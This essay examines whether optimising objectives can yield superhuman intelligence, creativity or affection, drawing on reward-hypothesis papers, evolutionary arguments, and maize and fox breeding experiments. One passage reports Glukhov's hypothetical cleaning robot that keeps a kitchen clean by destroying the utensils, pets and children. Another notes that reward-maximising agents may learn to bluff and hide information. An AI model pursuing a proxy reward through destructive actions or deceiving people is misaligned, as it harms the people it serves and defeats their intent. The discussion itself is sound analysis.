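# Whether optimising an objective can push intelligence, affection or creativity beyond human levels

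## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Developers improve machine-learning systems by optimisation. They choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as the share of games a program wins, and an algorithm changes the program in many small steps to increase that quantity. In chess and Go this has produced programs that no human can beat. Some people generalise from this, arguing that if developers pick an objective that rewards a human ability and optimise it hard enough, the result will eventually be better at it than people are. They mostly have reasoning, science or programming in mind. But the argument isn't specific to those abilities, so if it is sound, it should also apply to writing poems or caring about a friend.

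### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form the claim is that for every human capacity there is an objective which, with enough optimisation, yields a system beyond the best human at that capacity. Several writers come close to saying this. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), reads the history of deep learning as showing that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". A blog note, *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, makes a similar argument about language models: once a model is near human level at a task, and developers have some way to score better performance, the model soon overtakes people. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hold that a reward chosen for the purpose can in principle encode any behaviour at all. (Their main hypothesis, that intelligence arises from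 maximising even quite simple rewards, is separate and bolder.)

On a closer look all of these come with strings attached. Wei's sentence is about things people can measure, and he goes on to list five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the check correlates tightly with quality
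- solutions fall into an order from worse to better, where a bare pass or fail would tell the learner less

The blog note's claim depends on having a working way to judge what is "better". In Silver and colleagues' examples, such as a reward for identifying an object correctly, somebody must already know the correct answer.

That last assumption matters because without it the strong claim can be true but useless. For example, a reward could equal 1 whenever a system does exactly what a superhumanly kind person would do, and 0 otherwise. Such a reward exists mathematically, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing what that person would do, which is what we wanted to find out. So the strong claim is only interesting if people can specify and apply the objective before they have the performance they want.

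The weak form of the claim is that optimisation can push some capacities beyond the human level under stated conditions. One example, chess, is enough to make this true. The open questions are which other capacities meet the conditions and exactly what the conditions are.

### Terms

A *capacity* is something a person or system can do or be to a greater or lesser degree, such as proving theorems or being patient with a child. An *objective* is the quantity that a training or selection process increases. If a gardener keeps seed only from the heaviest tomatoes, the objective is weight, even if she also hopes for better taste.

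A *reward* is a single number that measures how well a learning system did. Silver and colleagues describe the reward in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, as 0 until the final move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. When a system receives rewards at many steps, the objective combines them as a plain sum, a sum that gives later rewards less weight, or an average per step. Using a single number is restrictive because someone must decide how much of one goal is worth how much of another before the reward can include both.

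There are two main ways to train a system. *Imitation learning* trains it to reproduce examples, usually of human behaviour, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote. *Reinforcement learning* trains it by trial and error, as when a game program tries moves and shifts towards those that led to more reward. Imitation learning aims to match what people do, while reinforcement learning aims to raise a score, which can rise above the level people reach. On this basis, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that copying people is enough for competence at many human skills but, on its own, probably not enough for superhuman intelligence in many important fields.

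A *verifier* is any procedure that can tell a better answer from a worse one, such as checking a completed Sudoku grid against the rules or having a judge score dives at a competition. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the capacity people want. Silver and Sutton suggest that an assistant helping someone learn Spanish could use the learner's exam results, a proxy for knowing Spanish, as its reward.

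### What "superhuman" has meant

The idea of a machine that surpasses human ability is older than any of the current methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

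Good's definition covers only intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a broader one in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He described a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. In a 2009 essay for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?*, he again counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote his better-known definition from 2014: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version omits the list of fields and the word "best".

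Definitions of superintelligence have included creativity from early on, but not affection, at least not by name. Social skill is different from affection, since a confidence trickster can have it without caring about the victim. Good expected that people would fear and respect ultraintelligent machines and "perhaps even" love them, but he was describing people's feelings rather than the machines'.

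Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends on which humans it has to beat, and the literature uses at least three comparisons.

The lowest bar is the average person, or someone a little above average. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Both use this bar to define human-level AI, which is reasonable, but it is a very low bar for "superhuman" because a decent club player would count as superhuman at chess.

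A stricter comparison is with the best person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale of AI performance proposed by Morris and colleagues. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" systems the 90th and "exceptional" systems the 99th, while only a system that outperforms every human is "superhuman". AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) points out that no single brain matches the best brain at everything. A machine that is superhuman at every task would therefore have to outperform the best person at each one, not just a single individual.

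The highest bar for superintelligence is to outperform humanity working together. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, the bar would rise as better tools made people more capable, and in the extreme case the experts could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it. Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community, on the grounds that they are not intellects and do badly at many things one brain does well, such as holding a conversation.

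How hard the claim is to satisfy depends on the bar. A system can surpass the average person by imitating experts, and expert judges can tell whether it has succeeded. A system that surpasses the best person has no one individual to copy, and it is less clear who is competent to judge it. "Superhuman" without a qualifier therefore means better than the best human at the capacity in question, because that is where the claim becomes contentious. The collective bar makes sense for research and engineering, but it is hard to apply to affection, since it is unclear how ten thousand well-coordinated people could love a child more than her mother does.

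### What has to be true of a capacity

For optimisation to carry a capacity past the best human, six conditions have to hold.

Optimisation can push an ability beyond human levels only if it is possible to do better than the best human. People already play perfect tic-tac-toe, so no amount of training will produce a better player. AI Impacts adds tasks such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number, where perfection may be possible but people already capture most of the value. Go, by contrast, leaves room for better play than the best human's. Even where quality cannot improve, a machine may still be faster or cheaper, though a faster tic-tac-toe player would not normally be called superhuman. Genewein and colleagues think intelligence as a whole is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least for large collectives of AI systems, but they accept that physics and complexity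 theory set limits further up.

The capacity must be expressible as an objective. People's ability to recognise the capacity can help with this, but it is not enough. Silver and colleagues note that human feedback can turn a goal like "I'll know it when I see it" into a reward, but somebody still has to decide whose feedback counts, what they give feedback on, and when they give it.

The training signal must rank performances that are better than any human's above those that only equal the best human's. Silver and Sutton see this condition as the main obstacle. They argue that if an expert scores a system's proposals in advance, the system cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They recommend signals that come from consequences instead, such as the opinion of someone who has eaten a cake rather than that of an expert who has read the recipe. They are right that the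 judge limits the system, but the limit is what the judge can recognise, which may be well above what the judge can do. For example, someone who could never solve a hard Sudoku can check the solution. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification, and much of the case for the claim depends on it.

Training must be able to reach those performances, which even a perfect verifier does not guarantee. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct proof of a famous conjecture. A system that never produces such a proof scores 0 on every attempt, so the algorithm has no information about which failures were more promising. Slow feedback causes a similar problem. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it makes people healthier would take years. A learner that needs a million trials cannot wait that long for each one.

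The score must keep tracking the capacity as optimisation pressure increases, where optimisation pressure means how far training has moved the system from its starting point. A proxy can track the capacity well across the range of ordinary human performance but stop tracking it outside that range. Good saw a small version of this problem in computer chess. A program might beat a grandmaster by using an opening trap stored in its memory, which he called a "hollow victory" because the program would have won without understanding chess. He proposed shuffling the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings would be useless. This would repair the proxy, which is easier to do in chess than in most other areas.

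Finally, it must be clear what having "more" of the capacity means. This is simple in a game with a winner. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, calls a system superhuman if a representative rational human player does not outperform it in any game, it outperforms that player in at least one, and human experts do not judge its strategy below average in any. But the paper concedes that the meaning of "superhuman" is unclear in some settings, including non-zero-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Friendship and marriage look more like these games than like chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the same doubt about intelligence, which in their view is not a single quantity.

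Better engineering might fix some of these conditions when they fail, but not all of them. It will not help if there is no room above the best human, or if "more" has no meaning. A missing verifier, however, may be something people can build with enough work. Wei observes that an answer key, or a good set of test cases for a program, makes a laborious check trivial. That is one reason to be careful with arguments that some capacity is out of reach because nobody can score it today.

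### Three unlike capacities

Intelligence meets these conditions most easily, at least in mathematics, programming and games. Proof checkers, test suites and final scores can rank performances that no human could have produced, and they don't depend on anyone's taste. But intelligence also includes strategy, judgement and common sense, where checks are slower and people disagree about the answers. Reaching superhuman intelligence in general therefore depends on either gains from checkable tasks carrying over to these abilities or researchers finding signals to optimise for them.

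For creativity, the first difficulty is finding a training signal, because a creative work has to be both new and good. A computer can estimate newness by comparing a work with earlier ones, but a page of random letters would also score highly. In the arts, quality depends on an audience, and today's approval is an uncertain guide to what later audiences will value. Mathematics and engineering avoid much of this problem, because a proof must be valid and a bridge must stand, whatever an audience thinks of them. The claim could easily hold for some kinds of creativity and not others.

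Affection is the hardest of the three to fit to the claim. Silver and colleagues mention emotions and creativity among the abilities that readers might consider as products of reward, but leave readers to work out how reward would produce them. It is easy to score outward signs of affection, such as warm words, attention and remembering a birthday, or to use the other person's own report of feeling cared for. But such a report measures an effect on the person who receives the affection, and a system could produce that effect without caring about anyone. It is also unclear what affection beyond the human maximum would be. A machine more attentive than the most devoted parent would score higher on attentiveness, but the child might well be worse off.

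## Why the best human need not be the limit, and where limits do exist

Optimisation can push a capacity beyond the best human only if a higher level is possible. For many capacities it probably is, and the main reason to think so comes from evolution. But some tasks have a best possible result, and people have already achieved it in a few of them.

### The argument from evolution

People naturally doubt that everything has a superhuman version. Superhuman chess exists, but it is hard to say what superhuman motherliness would be, or a superhuman talent for buying winning lottery tickets.

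The usual argument that abilities could exceed those of the best human starts from natural selection, which spreads whichever genes leave the most copies of themselves. Genes that made people cleverer, more inventive or more loving spread only when they also helped those people or their relatives to leave more descendants. If an ability comes in degrees, it would be a strange coincidence if this process had stopped exactly at the highest degree possible. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers makes this argument about intelligence. He would be surprised if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound, and sees little reason to think that human thought is near the limits that physics and computation may impose.

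The argument has a gap, though. Natural selection did not favour skill at tic-tac-toe either, yet people play it perfectly. No coincidence is needed to explain this, because perfect play is easy enough for a brain that evolved for other purposes. So the argument is convincing only for abilities whose ceiling is high compared with anything our ancestors needed, and we can't learn from evolution how high the ceiling is. In mathematics there is plenty of other evidence that it is high, since mathematicians keep proving theorems that earlier generations could not. In a lottery, by contrast, the draw is random, so nobody can be better than anyone else at choosing the winning numbers, and optimisation won't change that. It is harder to say how high the ceiling is for motherliness.

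### Love as a by-product

In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how a process without feelings could have produced love. Parents share genes with their children, so genes for loving one's children spread. But parents love the children themselves, including adopted ones, because people act on the feelings that evolved rather than calculating what would benefit their genes. Friendship between unrelated people could spread because hunter-gatherers dealt repeatedly with the same few people, so favours were returned.

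Dying for a friend is harder to explain. Yudkowsky argues that people can often tell a true friend from a fair-weather one and save their devotion for the true friend, so someone capable of real devotion gains stronger allies. He attributes care for all of humanity to empathy and a sense of fairness, combined with the human habit of arguing about what people should do.

Explanations like this are easy to invent and hard to test. One speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue complains that the last explanation could account for any behaviour. But the argument about ceilings doesn't depend on the details. If friendship spread because devoted friends made better allies, natural selection favoured as much devotion as allies could detect and reward, and there is no reason why that should be the most devotion possible.

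This account suggests that love can come out of an optimisation process that has no understanding of love, which supports the claim that people can get any capacity by optimising for it. But it also weakens that claim, because nobody set love as the objective. Yudkowsky writes that evolution's simple criterion "shattered into a thousand values", and which values emerged depended on how our ancestors lived. A different process with a different objective might produce great skill without love.

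### Why haven't people already evolved to be better?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn the evolutionary argument into a test. When someone proposes to improve a human trait, they ask why people have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the improvement may well have a hidden cost. They accept three types of answer:

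- Changed trade-offs: natural selection struck a balance that suited hunter-gatherers, and conditions are now different.
- Value discordance: people value some things that do not lead to more descendants.
- Evolutionary restrictions: natural selection could not produce the trait, or has not had time to.

Bostrom and Sandberg had drugs and genetic changes in mind, but the question is just as useful for considering whether a machine could exceed people in some capacity.

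All three answers apply to intelligence. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in newborns, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both constraints, so the best trade-off may now be a bigger or busier brain. There is also value discordance, since greater mathematical ability might make someone's life better without giving them more children. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children. Evolution was also restricted to what living cells can build out of proteins in water, so no animal could have evolved a silicon chip. This matters most for machines, which can use silicon and whose size isn't limited by a birth canal.

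*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the paper, adds that literacy and formal mathematics are so recent that there has been little selection for them specifically. A fairly minor change to the brain might therefore improve these skills a lot, perhaps at the expense of the sense of smell or the ability to navigate by landmarks.

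Creativity is a less clear case. Bostrom and Sandberg think that artistic and musical talent helped our ancestors attract mates, so natural selection partly favoured what people value here. They also report that selection through mating success seems to be stronger than selection through survival. This is some reason to think that people are closer to the limit in music than in algebra, though not a very strong one, since attracting a mate only requires outdoing local rivals. Changed trade-offs may also leave room for improvement. Our ancestors could die from testing an original idea about which berries to eat, whereas a modern inventor can usually fail without serious harm. Natural selection also had no way to give a brain an exact memory of every book and melody, which would be useful to anyone trying to make something new.

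For affection, Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could probably have evolved to make a similar substance, so extra compassion likely reduced reproductive success. Compassionate people would have been less able to threaten savage revenge. They might have spared enemies who later came back, and helped others more than they would ever be helped in return. These effects, though bad for the compassionate person's genes, could be good for everybody else. This mismatch between what evolution favours and what people value, called value discordance, answers the challenge of why we did not already evolve the trait if it is beneficial.

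The other two answers also apply to affection. Looking after someone takes time and food, and many people have more of both than hunter-gatherers did. Natural selection is also restricted in what it can maintain. Bostrom and Sandberg mention a theory that sociopathy persists because it is advantageous when rare. If everyone were extremely trusting and generous, the few who exploited them would do very well and leave many children, so natural selection could not keep a population that way even if all its members would be happier.

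Bostrom and Sandberg say only that a good answer to the challenge removes one reason to expect an improvement to fail. It doesn't prove that the improvement will work. The drug example also doesn't settle who benefits, since the person who takes the drug might be worse off. But the challenge does show that the evolutionary argument applies to affection and creativity as well as intelligence.

### What happens when someone selects for a trait

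Natural selection is usually slow because selection on any one trait in the wild tends to be weak. In one of Bostrom and Sandberg's examples, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Animal and plant breeders can work much faster because they choose a trait and let only the best individuals reproduce.

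The breeder's equation predicts the result for one generation:

R = h²S

Here S is how far the selected parents' average is above the population average. The heritability, h², is the proportion of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. R is how far the next generation's average moves. Suppose the heritability is 0.4 and a breeder keeps the top sixth of the population, whose average is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The next generation's average will rise by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 standard deviations. If nothing else changes, ten generations will raise it by 6 standard deviations.

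If the trait follows a bell curve, only about one individual in a billion is 6 standard deviations above the mean, so the average animal in the tenth generation would match the most extreme of a billion animals in the first. This assumes that nothing else changes, but selection uses up genetic variation, and extreme animals may be unhealthy or infertile.

Selective breeding has raised the average maize plant far above the best plant in the original population. In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins, at the University of Illinois, measured the oil and protein in 163 ears of maize and started four lines, selected for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each year he and his successors measured a sample of ears from each line and planted seed from roughly the most extreme fifth. The original maize had about 5% oil and 11% protein, and no ear had much more than 6% oil. After a hundred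 generations, the high-oil line averaged around 20% oil and the high-protein line around 30% protein.

The low lines had less room to change. Oil content can't fall below zero, and the low-oil line came so close that the researchers eventually stopped selecting it. The low-protein line levelled off at around 4 or 5%. The high lines kept rising under the same method.

The high lines yielded much less grain than ordinary commercial maize. Their extra protein was mostly of a kind that is poor in some of the nutrients people and pigs need, so protein content rose faster than nutritional value. Hopkins also kept no unselected line for comparison, which is a weakness because weather affects oil and protein. But the high and low lines grew in the same seasons, so weather can't explain the gap between them.

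The other experiment selected for a trait closer to affection. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team offered food to each cub while trying to stroke it, and scored how it reacted. They bred from only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They did not train the cubs, and they limited contact with people so that any change would come from breeding.

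By the sixth generation some cubs were whining for attention and licking people as dogs do, and the team put them in a new "elite" class. According to Lyudmila Trut, who took over the project when Belyaev died, the elite made up 18% of cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% after forty years. The team also bred a line for aggression, and when they gave cubs from one line to mothers from the other, the cubs still behaved largely like their genetic parents.

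Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which many biologists took to be side effects of selecting for tameness. In 2020 the biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues disputed this, pointing out that the foxes were descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already been selecting them for decades, and that photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes with white patches there. Belyaev had therefore not started with wild animals, and some of the supposed side effects were older than his experiment. Lord's criticism does not undermine the main result, that selection made the foxes much tamer.

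The experiments support a limited version of the claim that people can raise a trait by selecting for it. Selection took both oil content and a kind of friendliness in foxes well beyond where they started, but it isn't obvious how much of that friendliness was affection and how much was a lack of fear. The tests also differ in how well they can guide further selection. A chemist can measure 20% oil as easily as 5%, but once most foxes are in the top class, breeders can no longer use the class to pick out the friendliest.

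### Tasks with a ceiling

Some games have a provable limit on how well anyone can play. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta proved that a game of draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A perfect program can never lose, but it can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player ever, lost only a handful of serious games in about forty years, so even a perfect program could be only slightly better than he was.

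In other tasks the limit comes from the world's unpredictability. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses the example of weather. Forecasters can take only a limited number of measurements, and small errors in them grow over time. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then extends useful forecasts by only two days. Extending them by twenty days would require an initial error about a thousand times smaller. Even a very intelligent forecaster couldn't achieve that by thinking harder about the same measurements.

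Human affairs can be just as hard to predict. Sotala borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. History would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

Sotala mainly argues, however, that people can be far from a limit even where one exists. He cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. They were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. After a year the best forecasters, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Yet they had no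 special expertise in most of the subjects, and Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others.

This shows that most people are not near the limit, but not that the superforecasters aren't, which is what matters for going beyond the best human. Sotala's argument on that point is less direct. People can keep only a few causes in mind at once when they imagine how events will unfold, whereas a computer model can have thousands of variables. He also observes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, so a task may seem unpredictable only because people lack good tools.

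Still, better tools won't help much with some questions. Sotala reports that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. A machine might forecast somewhat further ahead, but if politics behaves like weather, each extra year will be much harder to add than the last.

### Diminishing returns

A capacity with no ceiling may still become harder and harder to improve. Sotala thinks that returns to greater intelligence probably diminish sharply at some point, but he sees no reason why that point should be at the human level. The birth canal, the brain's energy needs and slow signals between neurons seem to hold back human brains, but they have nothing to do with how useful further intelligence would be.

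He also cites a long study of exceptionally talented young people in the United States. Within the top 1% of ability, 32% of the top quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter, and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 3.8%. In a group selected at the level of one in 10,000, 19% had patents. Extra ability therefore seems to keep helping up to the top of the human range, although doctorates and patents also depend on opportunity, and the figures don't cover anything beyond that range.

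In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are vastly more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so chip makers had to spend far more on it to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip.

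Thorstad also worries about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster but one-tenth can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. He also cites a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

Much of this is persuasive against explosive growth. It is a weaker case for treating the best human as a limit, because linear improvement was enough to take chess and Go programs past every human player. The linear result also depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points gained multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Thorstad also accepts that diminishing returns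 may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In his example, one generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the next gains 5%, and the one after that gains 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. He treats separately the question of whether other abilities would rise along with intelligence.

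Chalmers replies that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. As evidence, he says that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and questions whether the difference between Turing and an average person really was small. Thorstad's argument is stronger. But even the pessimistic sequence in Chalmers's example would end with a machine 21% more intelligent than the best human if it began with one that was equally intelligent, to the extent that such percentages mean anything.

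Optimisation may also get stuck. Natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. Bostrom and Sandberg think this may be why people still have an appendix. Losing it altogether would probably help, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so natural selection can't shrink it gradually. A machine trained in small steps might get stuck in the same way. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop progress at the human level, because a mind could be improved in so many directions and designers can jump to a completely different design if they see a promising one.

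### Do creativity and affection have ceilings?

Creativity in mathematics and engineering has no known upper limit. There are infinitely many theorems, and although physics limits how strong or light a bridge can be, few designs come close to those limits. Thorstad's fishing argument still applies, since good ideas within an established field become harder to find. But some creative work opens a new field, where good ideas may be easier to find again.

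The arts are different because the audience can be the limit. A joke is not funny if nobody understands it, and if everyone in the room is already laughing as hard as they can, the comedian cannot get a bigger laugh from it. An artist who is much more inventive than her audience may gain little from being more inventive still. This limit can move, since audiences learn to enjoy work that baffled earlier generations, but it would still hold back a machine optimised to please people as they are today.

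Some parts of affection seem to have a maximum that people can reach, as tic-tac-toe does. If a father comforts a toddler with a grazed knee so well that she forgets about it, nobody could have comforted her better. Willingness to make sacrifices also has a maximum. A machine can't be willing to give more than everything it has, and many parents would die for their children.

In other respects, more affection may be worse after a certain point. Bostrom and Sandberg discuss a similar problem with the immune system. A more active immune system might protect people better from disease, but if it is too active it can attack the body. Parental protectiveness seems to work this way, because a child who is never allowed to take risks does not learn to cope with them. Optimisation could help find the right amount of protectiveness, but maximising protectiveness would be a mistake.

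There is more room to surpass people in patience, in understanding what someone needs, and in the number of people one can care for. Even devoted parents lose their temper when they are tired, and they often misunderstand why a teenager is upset. Nobody can pay close attention to a thousand people at once. These limits come from people's bodies and limited time, and a machine would not have to share them.

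## Writing a capacity down as an objective

Even if a machine could be more patient or more inventive than any human, a developer would need an objective to train it. In reinforcement learning, the developer builds that objective from rewards, so it matters which goals rewards can express.

### Two hypotheses about reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything we mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received step by step. "Expected" means averaged over what might happen, so a 50% chance of 10 points has an expected value of 5. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) connects this hypothesis to the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to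 achieve goals. If the hypothesis and the definition are both right, anyone who learns to build a good enough reward maximiser has learned to build an intelligent machine.

In 2021, Sutton, Silver and colleagues proposed the "reward is enough" hypothesis, that a system pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough world will need, and therefore acquire, most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, plan where to bury them and remember where they are. A machine that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and set up a company to quarry more pebbles. In an AIhub interview, *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that reward is enough to specify the problem but not the solution. Developers still have to find a learning method that achieves what the reward specifies.

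Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to social intelligence, which they define as the ability to understand other agents and interact with them effectively. Game theorists often model it as an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Silver and colleagues instead treat other people and machines as part of one agent's environment. An agent that can predict and influence them will usually get more reward, so if the environment contains people, maximising reward should produce social intelligence. They add that maximising reward can work better than playing an equilibrium strategy, because the agent can take advantage of other people's mistakes. It may also learn to bluff and hide information.

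This plausibly explains social skill, but not affection. The pebble collector has a reason to understand the people who help it, but no obvious reason to care what happens to them afterwards. It would learn to care only if caring were the best way to get pebbles.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a related objection using one of Silver and colleagues' own examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They say the robot would have to learn to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also keep the kitchen clean for ever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. The designer can add rules against this, but then a human is supplying part of the intelligence, and has to check the rules again whenever the household changes, for example when the family gets a new pet. Silver and colleagues suggest that the reward could come from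 a person who inspects the kitchen now and then, but that person would presumably notice the harm only after it had happened. Glukhov's example shows that a developer can't count on getting the particular abilities she hoped for. It doesn't show that simple rewards fail to produce abilities, since destroying the household would also require some.

Someone who wants a specific capacity therefore has to aim at it, and whether that is possible depends on the reward hypothesis.

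### Which goals fit into a reward

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They start with histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. For example, a father hears his daughter crying, goes upstairs, sees a broken toy and offers to mend it. A goal is a ranking of histories from worse to better. Since nobody can be sure what an action will lead to, the goal must also rank lotteries, which produce different histories with different probabilities.

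The ranking can be the designer's rather than the machine's, and she may base it on information the machine can't access. For instance, she might judge a robot nanny partly by how the child is doing ten years later.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a theory of rational choice that rests on four conditions, or axioms. If A, B and C are lotteries, the axioms are:

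- Completeness: for any A and B, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C is at least as good as a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C. The same goes for any other C and any other probability above zero, and it works in reverse too.
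- Continuity: if A is best, B is in the middle and C is worst, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four exactly when we can assign every history a number, called its utility, such that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes how to find these numbers. The method assigns a utility of 1 to the best history and 0 to the worst. If an ordinary evening with your daughter is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best evening and a 20% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.8. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

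To argue that goals should obey the independence axiom, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh imagine that someone has tossed a coin but not shown you the result. If it landed heads, you get C whatever you choose, and if it landed tails, you get your choice of A or B. Your choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so you should choose whichever of A and B you prefer.

The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it will waste money. Suppose Jane prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she has C, she'll pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his lecture notes on *Risk*, points out that this version doesn't work if Jane can see what is coming, because she'll stop after the first swap. In a cleverer version that does work, she can either buy A now for a penny or make a series of free choices that could leave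 her with A, B or C. She foresees that she would end up choosing B, so she pays the penny for A, although she could have had A for nothing.

### The axiom about timing

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to a whole history, whereas a learning system receives a reward at each step. Developers can always define the reward for a step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on that whole history. They usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

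Bowling and colleagues show that this requires a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their values by a number from 0 to 1, which depends on the step but not on the futures. The step can therefore make the difference smaller, but can't reverse it.

Their theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are utilities that represent it and obey this equation:

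u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The symbols mean:

- t is a single step, made up of one observation and one action
- h is the history that comes after it, and t·h is the two joined together
- u is utility, which is 0 for an empty history
- r(t) is the reward for the step
- γ(t), or gamma, is the number from 0 to 1 that determines how much everything after the step counts

Suppose a history has three steps with rewards of 2, 3 and 4, and gamma is always 0.5. We work backwards. The last step alone is worth 4. The last two are worth 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and all three are worth 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. If gamma were always 1, the utility would be the plain total, 9. If gamma is 0 at some step, rewards after that step don't count, as when a game ends.

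Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot on a square grid that should go all the way round, either clockwise or anticlockwise, without turning back halfway. Whether a clockwise move is good depends on which way the robot was already going, so no reward based only on its position and its move can express the task.

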